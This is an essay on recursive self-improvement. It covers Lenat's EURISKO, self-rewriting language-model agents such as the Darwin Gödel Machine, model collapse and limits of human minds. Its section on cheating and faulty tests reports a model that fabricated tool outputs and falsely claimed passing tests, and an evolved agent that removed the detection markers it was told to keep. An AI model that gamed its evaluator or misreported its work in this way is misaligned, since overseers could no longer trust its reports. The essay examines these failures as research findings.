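Small changes to Lisp code had often produced useful mathematical concepts, but at first this did not work for heuristics. Lenat stored each heuristic as two large pieces of Lisp, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and many of these pieces ran to more than a page. When he let heuristics modify each other in this form, the results were almost always useless or worse. Over six years he and his colleagues split the pieces into dozens of specialised slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. Small changes often produced useful heuristics only after this. EURISKO could add new kinds of slot itself, and did so about once for every seven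 heuristics it found, but people had designed most of the new notation, which was one of the most important improvements to the program.

The explanation is plausible and accounts for both the early success and the later failure, but it is unclear how well it has been tested. Lenat acknowledged that his argument was circular, since he had drawn his conclusions from the same experiences they were meant to explain. Other parts of the program also changed during those six years. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich pointed out that Lenat had blamed AM's limits first on its heuristics and later on its representation, and that nobody had run follow-up studies to determine which was right.

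### Criticism and the recovered code

Other researchers had trouble working out what AM did. Ritchie and Hanna (1984, reprinted in Partridge 1990) used it as an example of an impressive program whose techniques were "somewhat obscure". They objected that a written theory may not match the program that supposedly supports it. Readers who see the program perform well may then wrongly take its performance as evidence for the theory.

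Lenat accepted some of the criticism. His thesis listed 243 heuristics, but the program contained about 150 pieces of code for them, some very large, because he had merged several rules into one. He also agreed that the parts his critics found obscure, which wrote and tested small Lisp programs, were central to AM's success. This makes the criticism more serious, because readers of the thesis could not easily tell how much of that success came from the heuristics and how much from the code for writing Lisp.

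Ken Haase's work at MIT provides some independent support for the basic method. He rebuilt EURISKO as a program called CYRANO, which also arrived at numbers and arithmetic from operations on sets. But Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM.

Lenat later said he had kept no copy of either program. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how the programmer White_Flame found both in November 2023 in an archive of old Stanford files, which had been password-protected until Lenat's death that year. Another user then ran EURISKO on a modern version of its original Lisp system "with almost no changes". This shows that the recovered program works, but not that it can repeat the reported discoveries. The version Lenat used at Xerox had built up years of changes in memory and is probably lost, so it may never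 be possible to check the Traveller results in full.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Researchers who call unlimited self-improvement a "bootstrap fallacy" usually cite AM and EURISKO as examples, although Hall noted that the two programs came closest to the kind of learning people wanted. More broadly, he wrote, programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area their designers had chosen, while general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, reached a similar limit.

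Past failures alone cannot show that every future program will fail, so the view needs a general reason. One proposed reason is that any learner fast enough to be useful must have an inductive bias that makes it too narrow to improve forever.

Suppose a learner must learn a rule that answers yes or no for any object with ten yes-or-no features. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different objects. After the learner has seen the answers for 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ rules, or about 17 million, still fit those answers. For each of the 24 remaining objects, exactly half of these rules give yes and half give no, so a learner with no preference among the rules can only guess.

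Now suppose the learner considers only rules that depend on a single feature. There are ten such rules if yes always means the feature is present, and four well-chosen examples are enough to find the right one. But this learner can never discover a rule such as "yes if the first two features differ".

The argument works for a learner that permanently excludes some hypotheses. It is weaker against one that only tries some hypotheses before others, because such a learner can still reach the rest later, though perhaps so much later that the difference hardly matters in practice. A learner can also change its bias, as EURISKO did when it stopped replacing AND with OR. Hall similarly suggested that general learning can build up its bias from experience. The method for changing the bias is itself biased, but this does not mean that the process must stop at any particular level.

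Hall also argued that if every search stalls as its products become more complex, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. He inferred that evolution has some way of narrowing the search as complexity grows. EURISKO's experiments with simulated animals show how this might work. The animals hardly improved with random mutations but improved quickly once heuristics linked changes that belonged together, such as thicker fur and smaller ears. Lenat did not know whether anything similar happens in nature. Evolution has also had billions of years and enormous populations, so Hall's inference is suggestive at best.

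### The cost of Hall's reply

Hall's main reply was that the evidence for the bootstrap fallacy comes from brains and programs below universality, his hypothetical level at which a system can improve itself without limit. The logic is sound, because the existence of many machine tools that cannot reproduce does not show that von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton is impossible.

But one could explain away any failure with the same reply, by concluding that the program was below the threshold. A failure could count against the theory only if there were some way to tell which side of the threshold a program was on before seeing whether it stalled. Hall did suggest that the threshold lies roughly near the ability of a research scientist, but this does little to identify the features a program would need.

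A more specific proposal could be tested. If the threshold were the ability to change one's own heuristics and notation, EURISKO would have been above it, and its continued dependence on Lenat would be evidence against the proposal. EURISKO would have been below the threshold if a program also had to program well enough to edit its own control code without breaking it. This second version could be tested on programs that write code well.

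## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

Unlike EURISKO, language models write code well enough to edit a program's control code, and since 2023 researchers have built programs around them that rewrite themselves. Several of these programs improved a great deal on programming tests before levelling off. The language model inside them usually stays the same, so it is hard to tell whether they level off because they are below some threshold or because they cannot change their most important part.

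### Weights and scaffolds

Training sets the numbers inside a language model, called its weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. On its own, the model only takes in text and produces more text. Programmers turn it into an agent that can act by writing an ordinary program around it, often called a scaffold. The scaffold contains the model's prompt (its instructions), tools such as a file editor, and the control code that runs the model's commands and determines when to stop.

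A better scaffold can make a model perform much better without changing its weights. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of its attempts. If the scaffold allows three independent attempts and can reliably recognise a correct one, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues classify self-improving systems by what they change. Some revise only the prompt, and others build a memory or a library of skills. GENOME, a system from 2026, evolves small sets of extra weights attached to the model. The systems most like EURISKO rewrite the scaffold.

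An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023. They wrote a short program, the "improver", that prompts a language model for several better versions of any program it receives, scores them and returns the best. Then they ran the improver on its own code. With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers did better on test problems, and some used search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average results got worse over repeated rounds.

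That contrast resembles von Neumann's threshold quite closely, since the same procedure was degenerative with one model and productive with another. But STOP ran for only a few rounds, so it could show whether improvement starts, not whether a system above the threshold would keep improving.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-studied system of this kind comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but relies on tests instead of proofs. It begins with an archive that contains a single simple agent with two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view a file or overwrite the whole of it. Each iteration then has four steps:

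1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the most promising agents attempt 200 in total.
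4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no offspring gets about 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the lower-scoring agent. This keeps the system from working only on whichever agent is ahead.

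The researchers ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems reported by users of open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the agent's changes fix them. Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages. To find out which parts of the system mattered, they also ran versions with one feature removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
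| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The comparison with a fixed improver is the best evidence that the improvement was recursive. When the starting agent made every change, scores rose early, but the gains then tapered off. When improved agents made the changes, final scores were 10 or 11 points higher, and 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% under the fixed improver. Three repeat runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap on that benchmark is unlikely to be due to chance.

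The archive mattered even more. Without it, one bad edit handicaps every later agent, because the damaged agent has to make the next change. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. In Avida, the evolution of EQU also involved harmful mutations.

The 38.0% score on Polyglot comes from the same tasks the system used to choose among its agents, so some of the gain was probably due to chance. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

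Many of the changes were fairly ordinary software engineering. One agent replaced its tool for overwriting whole files with one for changing a specific piece of text. Others made several attempts at a task and asked a model to pick the best. The SWE-bench improvements worked with other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved agent 59.5%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues draw the same conclusion from Polyglot, but the evidence is poor. The score rose from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain of about three tasks out of 225 in each case. Most of the changes found on Polyglot seem to have helped only o3-mini, the OpenAI model used during the search.

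### Cheating and faulty tests

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool command and result instead of using the tool. It once reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points. Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 points out of 2 through real improvements. Another got a perfect 2 by removing the markers from the log, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could then keep inventing results without being detected.

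EURISKO's H59 had cheated in much the same way. The researchers had already hidden the scoring functions, and found that cheating was more frequent when these were visible. But the markers were in the agent's own code, so hiding the functions protected only part of the evaluator.

An evaluator can also be wrong without any cheating. The experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a perfect programmer might score only about 84%. Some of the benchmark's problems had also appeared in leading models' training data.

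This makes small differences near the top of the scale hard to interpret, but it does not invalidate the Darwin Gödel Machine's result. The system's best score was far below 84%, and the starting agent used the same model, so that agent should have benefited from leaked problems too.

### Choosing ancestors and evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect.

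Their own system chooses parents by pooling each agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 10 of 20 tasks and its two offspring pass 8 and 9. Agent B passes 8, but its offspring pass 11 and 12. A is the better programmer, but A's family has passed 27 of 60 tasks and B's has passed 31, so the system is more likely to build on B. The pooled score had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench.

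With this method, the best agent solved 56.7% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference is two tasks, but the search needed less than half the computing time. In a longer run on all 500 problems, a stronger starting agent improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 problems from another set that the search had not used, it improved from 34.8% to 40.1%, solving one more problem than a leading human-designed agent with the same model.

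Other researchers have changed how much of itself an agent can edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that diagnoses failures and requests improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can rewrite this procedure too, because it is part of the same program that does the tasks. Live-SWE-agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a task.

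*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest reported gain. Earlier systems based each change on a single failure, which may have had a cause peculiar to one task. Liu and colleagues also let an agent compare its own attempts at two tasks, or its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the difference between the two attempts indicates what to fix.

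Changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the same scaffold. No whole number of tasks out of 225 comes to 50.8%, so the two Qwen scores may come from different sets of tasks, and the gain may be somewhat inflated. Even so, it suggests that scaffold changes can raise scores much more than they did in the early experiments.

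### Letting the evaluator improve

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator evolves along with the agents. The system divides the search into periods. During each period, a fixed evaluator scores the agents while the system develops possible replacements for that evaluator. At the end of the period, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better on a separate set of examples with known correct answers. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

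They tried this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the model. One search used only the benchmark's tests, and the other added an evolving code reviewer. The two searches had found about equally good agents at equal cost, but then the one with fixed tests stopped improving while the other continued. On tasks that neither search had used, the best agent from the tests-only search scored 75.0% and the best from the search with a reviewer scored 82.1%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 tasks, in which case the difference would be two tasks. With a standard scaffold, the model scored 68.8% at the same low reasoning effort and 83.0% at high effort, so letting it think for longer helped about as much as the self-rewriting.

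An evolving evaluator is most useful where no automatic test exists, which is also where it is hardest to check. In an experiment on writing mathematical proofs, three AI graders gave the evolved agent an average of 4.33 out of 7 and a human-designed system 4.07. One of the graders had evolved in the same search as the agent. Without that grader's scores, the evolved agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. In another experiment, an evolved reviewer accepted AI-written scientific papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting papers that earlier ones had wrongly accepted.

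The evaluator in this system can change, but people supplied the correct answers that determine whether a change counts as an improvement.

### Systems that affect the weights

None of the systems that rewrote their scaffolds also retrained their models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, came closer. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs the results through an automatic test and builds on the best. One program it improved, a matrix-multiplication routine that Google uses to train Gemini, became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

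This is a real loop, because Gemini helped make the training of its successors more efficient. But a 1% saving allows only about 1% more training, and a faster routine does not make the resulting model better at finding the next improvement. People also chose which programs to improve and wrote the tests.

Other systems train on material they produce themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write study notes on a passage and then train on them. It could then answer 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, up from about 33%. But as it learned new passages, it tended to forget earlier ones.

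R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with two copies of one model. One copy writes mathematics questions that the other finds difficult. The other answers each question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. After three rounds, a small model had gained about 6.5 percentage points on mathematics tests. Over the same rounds, the share of these majority answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%, because the questions got harder while the system still judged answers by majority vote. When the researchers ran more rounds, performance eventually fell.

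| System | What improves | What stays fixed | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | Weights | A scoring function for each problem |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold | Weights, parent selection | Programming tests |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The scaffold and the learned evaluators | Weights, answers that people supplied | Tests and learned judges |
| AlphaEvolve | Selected programs, including training code | Its own search procedure | Automatic tests that people wrote |
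| R-Zero | Weights | The training procedure | Majority vote of the model's own answers |

### Correcting answers without outside feedback

R-Zero's difficulty is an example of a general problem with systems that judge their own work. The simplest case is a model that reviews its answer and tries to correct it. Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often did worse on reasoning problems after such a review, unless they received outside feedback on which answers were wrong.

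Some arithmetic shows why. Let a be the share of answers that are correct. Suppose that a review fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a correct one with probability b. After the review, the share of correct answers is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose each review corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers (f = 0.30) and spoils 5% of its correct ones (b = 0.05). After one review, a model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 69%, but one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5% because it has nine times as many correct answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix. If f and b stay the same, repeated reviews move both models toward f / (f + b), or about 86%. A reliable test that prevents the model from changing correct answers makes b zero and raises the limit to 100%.

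A model can get better at reviewing, which raises f or lowers b. Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind achieved this in 2024 by training a model to correct itself, and newer models generally check their own work much better than those of 2023. But Kumar's training used known correct answers, so the model still relied on outside feedback, only during training instead of during review.

### Model collapse

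The other failure occurs when each model trains on text that the previous one wrote. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare subject, and a model learns this frequency exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents, the chance that none mentions the subject is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a successor trained only on those documents may never learn that the subject exists, in which case the models that follow it won't either. Common subjects take much longer to disappear, so each generation's output tends to be less varied than the previous generation's.

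Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" and demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each generation of a small language model on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10% of the original human text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

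In 2026 the computer scientist Hector Zenil turned this into a general argument against unlimited self-improvement. He modelled a system that trains on a mixture of its own output and outside data, and argued that it must degenerate as the outside share approaches zero. The system loses variety because its samples are limited, and its picture of the world drifts at random because nothing corrects it. Zenil argued that the cause is learning from finite samples, so a better neural network design would not prevent the decline. He also thought that an imperfect evaluator would lead to a similar collapse.

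One reply is that developers need not throw old data away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that, in a simple statistical model, the error after n generations is proportional to n if each generation's data replace the last. If the data accumulate instead, the error is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. After 100 generations the two figures are 100 and about 1.63. The original data make up only 1% of the total by then, so a shrinking outside share does not by itself cause collapse.

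Another reply is to check the output before training on it. AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on its own games without collapsing, because the rules of Go determined who had won each one. Running a program or checking a proof can provide the same kind of check in other fields. This is a good answer to the claim that errors must build up, but only a partial answer to the claim about variety. A test that rejects bad solutions cannot select a good one that the model never proposes, so finding those solutions requires exploration or new data.

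Zenil's argument is convincing for a system that discards its old data and has no reliable evaluator, but it doesn't apply to agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose weights never change and whose tests come from outside the system.

### Why the curves level off

The threshold explanation is that these systems level off because they are not yet good enough at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues take this view and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine's dependence on outside benchmarks as a sign of it. The alternative explanation is that the systems' fixed parts limit how much the rest can improve.

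Some direct evidence supports the alternative. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent from 50.0% to 59.5% without further rewriting, but did not improve the starting agent. This suggests that the scaffold was the main limit at the start and that the model had become an important limit by the end. The DeepSWE experiment similarly suggests that the evaluator was a limit, since the search continued to improve only when its evaluator did, although a difference of two tasks is weak evidence.

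Part of the levelling is also built into the tests. Liu and colleagues use a simple model in which a scaffold has L features, d of them are faulty, and each task needs k features to work. The chance of solving a task is then about

((L − d) / L)ᵏ

If an agent has 100 features and each task needs five of them, it solves 33% of tasks with 20 faults, 59% with 10 faults, and all of them with none. Once the score reaches 100%, it cannot rise further, however good the agent is at improving itself. An agent that scores 93.3% on Polyglot is already close to that limit.

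The fixed parts therefore explain the plateaus reasonably well, and the plateaus are poor evidence for a threshold and no evidence against one. STOP's results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest that a model needs some minimum ability before this kind of loop works. There could be another, higher threshold, but no experiment has yet let the scaffold, the weights and the evaluator all improve together for long enough to find out.

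An experiment to tell the explanations apart could start with four models of increasing ability and run each under four conditions:

- fixed weights and a fixed set of tasks
- fixed weights and new, harder tasks after each round
- retraining after each round and a fixed set of tasks
- retraining after each round and new, harder tasks

All the runs would get the same amount of computing, and the agents would have no access to the tests or the scoring code. Task scores are a rather poor predictor of the ability to make improvements, so the researchers would also measure that ability directly. They would give every tenth generation the original starting agent and a fixed budget, then measure how far it could improve that agent on unseen tasks. If generation 0 raised the score from 20% to 30% and generation 40 raised it from 20% to 38%, generation 40 would be better at making improvements.

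| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Retraining and new tasks raise the plateau for all four models | The fixed parts were the limit |
| They help the stronger models keep improving, but the weaker ones still level off early | A threshold lies between the two groups |
| The plateau rises gradually from the weakest model to the strongest in every condition | Ability matters, but there is no sharp threshold |

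With three repeats, the experiment would take 48 runs. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so 48 runs done one after another would take about 96 weeks, not counting retraining. Small models and short tasks would make the experiment faster, but the small models might all be below the threshold.

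## The individual human mind

If there is a threshold above the level that language-model agents have reached, the people who design those agents may well be past it. They can't rewrite their own brains, but they can learn, and some are trying to build minds better than theirs. Given enough time, a single person might therefore be able to improve their own mind, or the design of a successor, without limit.

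### Turing's comparison with a nuclear pile

In 1950 Alan Turing discussed the objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He compared such a machine to a nuclear pile (an early reactor) below critical size, where an entering neutron causes a small disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

Turing suggested that minds work in a similar way, with ideas in place of neutrons. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one of them produces less than one new idea on average. He thought a small proportion were "supercritical" and might develop one idea into a whole theory, while animal minds seemed definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, but did not claim the comparison was a convincing argument.

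Let m be the average number of new ideas that each idea produces. One idea from outside then leads to this many ideas in total:

1 + m + m² + m³ + …

If m is below 1, the sum is 1 / (1 − m), which gives 2 ideas for m = 0.5, 10 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99. If m is 1.1, the sum has no limit, and the 50th round alone contains about 117 ideas. The threshold at m = 1 is therefore sharp, even if m varies smoothly from person to person. But output also rises steeply just below the threshold, so it would be hard to tell from a person's output which side they were on.

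The comparison is about the number of ideas, not their quality, so a supercritical mind could produce endless variations on a bad theory. m also stays constant, so the mind has more and more ideas without getting better at having them. For recursive self-improvement, some of the ideas would have to raise m, as learning algebra does for someone who works on physics problems.

### Chimpanzees and people

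Hall argued both sides of whether human intelligence is universal in his sense. Against it, he pointed out that chimpanzees learn many things but will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and humans may just have a higher ceiling. No human has ever shown runaway self-improvement. Children learn very quickly, but in fixed phases, and then settle into a fairly static understanding of the world.

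Chimpanzees show that a mind can learn without being able to design its equal. They provide little evidence about where the human limit is, since they cannot begin the task. The absence of runaway improvement in people is better evidence, although each person has had only a few decades to work and no way to redesign their brain.

Hall cited the enormous difference between humans and other apes as evidence for universality. When he wrote, there were about 100,000 chimpanzees, and that many humans were born roughly every eight hours. Yet the two species have almost the same genes. Hall concluded that our ancestors had crossed "some mental watershed". He made a similar argument about Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than ours but whose technology hardly changed in 100,000 years. He suspected that their minds were more specialised, while ours are general.

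The timing is a problem for this argument. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If a general mind were enough for rapid progress, it is hard to see why progress took so long to start. Something other than the individual mind must therefore explain part of the difference between people and chimpanzees today.

Hall also noted that many people feel no fixed limit to what they could learn with enough time. But we might not notice a limit, because we are not aware of the ideas we can't have. Hall's example of a built-in limit is our inability to picture a four-dimensional object. But mathematicians have found ways to describe such objects and predict their properties, and this gets easier with practice. People can therefore get around some of these limits, though perhaps not all. Hall acknowledged that many people reach a limit in mathematics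 or music, while a few, such as Leibniz and von Neumann, seemed to have no trouble with any field.

### The suggestion of an IQ of 140

Hall suggested that the average human mind may be just below universality. He thought a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, which he said was consistent with roughly 1% of people becoming scientists or engineers. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially.

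The evidence for this cutoff is poor. Hall took the figure of 140 from a website, and the share of people who become scientists depends on how many jobs there are and who wants them. He assumed that scientists outside the brightest 1% and non-scientists inside it cancel out. The two groups may be equal in size, but every successful scientist well below the cutoff is a counterexample to the claim that research requires an IQ that high, and there seem to be many. In 1967 J. Gibson and P. Light reported an average IQ of about 127 for 148 scientists at the University of Cambridge.

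Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, also failed to qualify for Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, which had a cutoff close to Hall's. Lubinski and Benbow (2006) explain in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that Terman's test was highly verbal. They believe a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified both men.

IQ is also the wrong scale for self-improvement, because it compares people with others of their own age. In his Foresight Institute essay, Hall himself observed that IQ is usually stable over a person's life. A physicist may know far more at 50 than at 20 and have the same IQ. If research did require a certain IQ, that would limit who can contribute to science, but it wouldn't show whether anyone's mind can improve without limit.

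### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded this study at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It is useful for testing Hall's suggestion because its first three groups came from the top 1% of ability, which begins at an IQ of about 137. Almost all of these people were therefore near or above his cutoff.

Stanley and his successors looked for 12- and 13-year-olds who had scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test. Such tests are too easy to distinguish between the most able children, so the researchers also gave them the SAT, an American college entrance test for students four or five years older. It has separate scores for mathematical and verbal reasoning. The first three groups had successively higher cutoffs:

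| Years | People | Minimum score | Level of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | 2,188 | 390 in mathematics or 370 verbal | Top 1 in 100 |
| 1976–1979 | 778 | 500 in mathematics or 430 verbal | Top 1 in 200 |
| 1980–1983 | 501 | 700 in mathematics or 630 verbal | Top 1 in 10,000 |

The researchers later added two more groups, for a total of more than 5,000 people, and planned to follow them for 50 years.

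Lubinski and Kell (2018), in *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students With Intellectual Gifts*, report results for 2,329 participants from the top 1%, divided into quarters by their combined SAT scores at age 13. The average score was 858 in the bottom quarter and 1,231 in the top quarter. At least 25 years later, the researchers looked at five outcomes: a doctorate, a scientific publication, a literary publication, a patent, and an income in the top 5% of the population. The odds of each outcome were 2.3 to 5 times as high for the top quarter as for the bottom quarter. A ratio of odds differs from a ratio of percentages. If 10% of the bottom quarter had patents, an odds ratio of 3 would mean that 25% of the top quarter did.

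The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population, according to Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*. They also give results for two groups from the top 1 in 10,000. One came from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth and the other from a similar programme at Duke University:

| Group | Doctorate | Peer-reviewed publication | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General US population | Under 2% | Under 1% for science | About 1% |
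| Precocious Youth, 320 people | 44% | 24% | 15% |
| Duke, 259 people | 37% | 39% | 9% |

Differences in education do not seem to explain the pattern. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, grouped 1,586 participants by their highest degree. Among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, participants with higher mathematics scores at age 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication.

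A reviewer suggested that high scores might have helped participants get into better universities. Park and colleagues therefore compared 240 people who had attended one of the top 15 American graduate schools with 766 who had studied at other graduate schools. The top quarter did better in both groups, so university prestige alone can't easily explain the results. High scores might still have helped in other ways, for example by attracting better teaching at school.

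### Whether the gradient rules out a cutoff

The study is strong evidence against the view that differences in ability stop mattering above a certain level. Lubinski and Benbow conclude there is no such level. If an IQ of 140 were all that research required, we would expect similar results throughout the top 1%, but the results keep improving as ability rises.

A gradient in test scores can nevertheless hide a sharp cutoff in the ability that matters, because tests measure that ability imperfectly. Suppose that 30% of people above some hidden cutoff obtain a patent and only 5% of those below it do. Suppose also that the share of people above the cutoff rises from 20% in the lowest-scoring quarter to 80% in the highest:

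| Quarter by test score | Share above the cutoff | Share with a patent |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 40% | 15% |
| Third | 60% | 20% |
| Highest | 80% | 25% |

The patent rate rises in even steps although the underlying ability has only two levels. The odds ratio between the highest and lowest quarters is 3, within the range the study found. The study therefore makes a sharp cutoff on the IQ scale unlikely, but it can't rule out a cutoff in some other ability that IQ tests measure only roughly.

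The participants might also all be universal in Hall's sense and differ in speed, and the faster ones would still have more patents after 25 years. The first three groups contain nobody from well below the top 1%, so they cannot show what happens as people cross Hall's cutoff from below. Patents are only indirect evidence about the ability to design a better mind.

Such a cutoff may not apply to any one ability. In the late 1970s, 563 participants also took tests of spatial reasoning. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or an academic publication, and the researchers tried to predict their fields from their scores at 13. Mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation between fields, and adding spatial scores raised this to 18%. According to *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and their pattern of abilities predicts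 the field. Designing minds could similarly require a particular combination of abilities rather than a minimum IQ.

### Limits of speed, memory and kind

Some differences between minds are clearly differences of speed. In three weeks on a summer course, participants who had scored 500 could learn a full high-school course, and those who had scored 700 could learn at least twice as much. The slower group could presumably catch up by studying for longer.

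More time does not always make up for learning slowly, because people forget. Suppose somebody learns 10 facts a day and forgets 1% of everything they know each day. At 1,000 facts, they forget 10 a day and stop making progress. With the same rate of forgetting, a person who learns 5 facts a day gets stuck at 500. If understanding a theory requires knowing 700 facts at once, the first person can understand it but the second cannot, even in an infinite lifetime.

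In that case, forgetting turns a limit on learning speed into a fixed ceiling on how much a person can know. But the ceiling is easy to raise. If the second person keeps notes that reduce forgetting to 0.5% a day, their ceiling also rises to 1,000 facts. Diagrams can help in a similar way when an idea has too many parts to keep in mind at once.

A limit of kind would be one that no amount of time, memory or note-taking could remove. A dog with unlimited time and a perfect memory would probably still not understand calculus. People disagree about whether anything is similarly beyond humans.

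### Deutsch and McGinn on what people can understand

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained. The brain can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory, and computers can supply more of both. Deutsch thought that if a more intelligent being could understand something we never could, even with such help, part of the world would be inexplicable. He considered that idea no better than belief in the supernatural.

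The philosopher Colin McGinn reached the opposite conclusion in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). A mind is "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't produce the concepts the theory needs. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and we can grasp things that monkeys can't, so McGinn saw no reason to think we can grasp everything. His main example was the link between brain and consciousness. He argued that we can't form the concept that connects them, because introspection shows us only consciousness and observing the brain shows us only its physical properties. He still held that the connection involves nothing supernatural.

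Deutsch's appeal to the supernatural does not answer McGinn, because something that humans can't explain might still have an ordinary explanation that another kind of mind could understand. The argument from computation is better. Hall used a version of it in the Foresight Institute essay, where he argued that a community of scientists, given enough centuries, could understand anything a hyperhuman mind could, because the scientists could simulate any computer.

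But a person can simulate a mind without sharing its understanding. A clerk who follows a chess program with pencil and paper can play excellent moves without knowing why they are good. The simulation would also be slow. If a machine performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the clerk performs one, the clerk needs about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the machine's computation. The argument shows that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation, but not that the person would understand the result.

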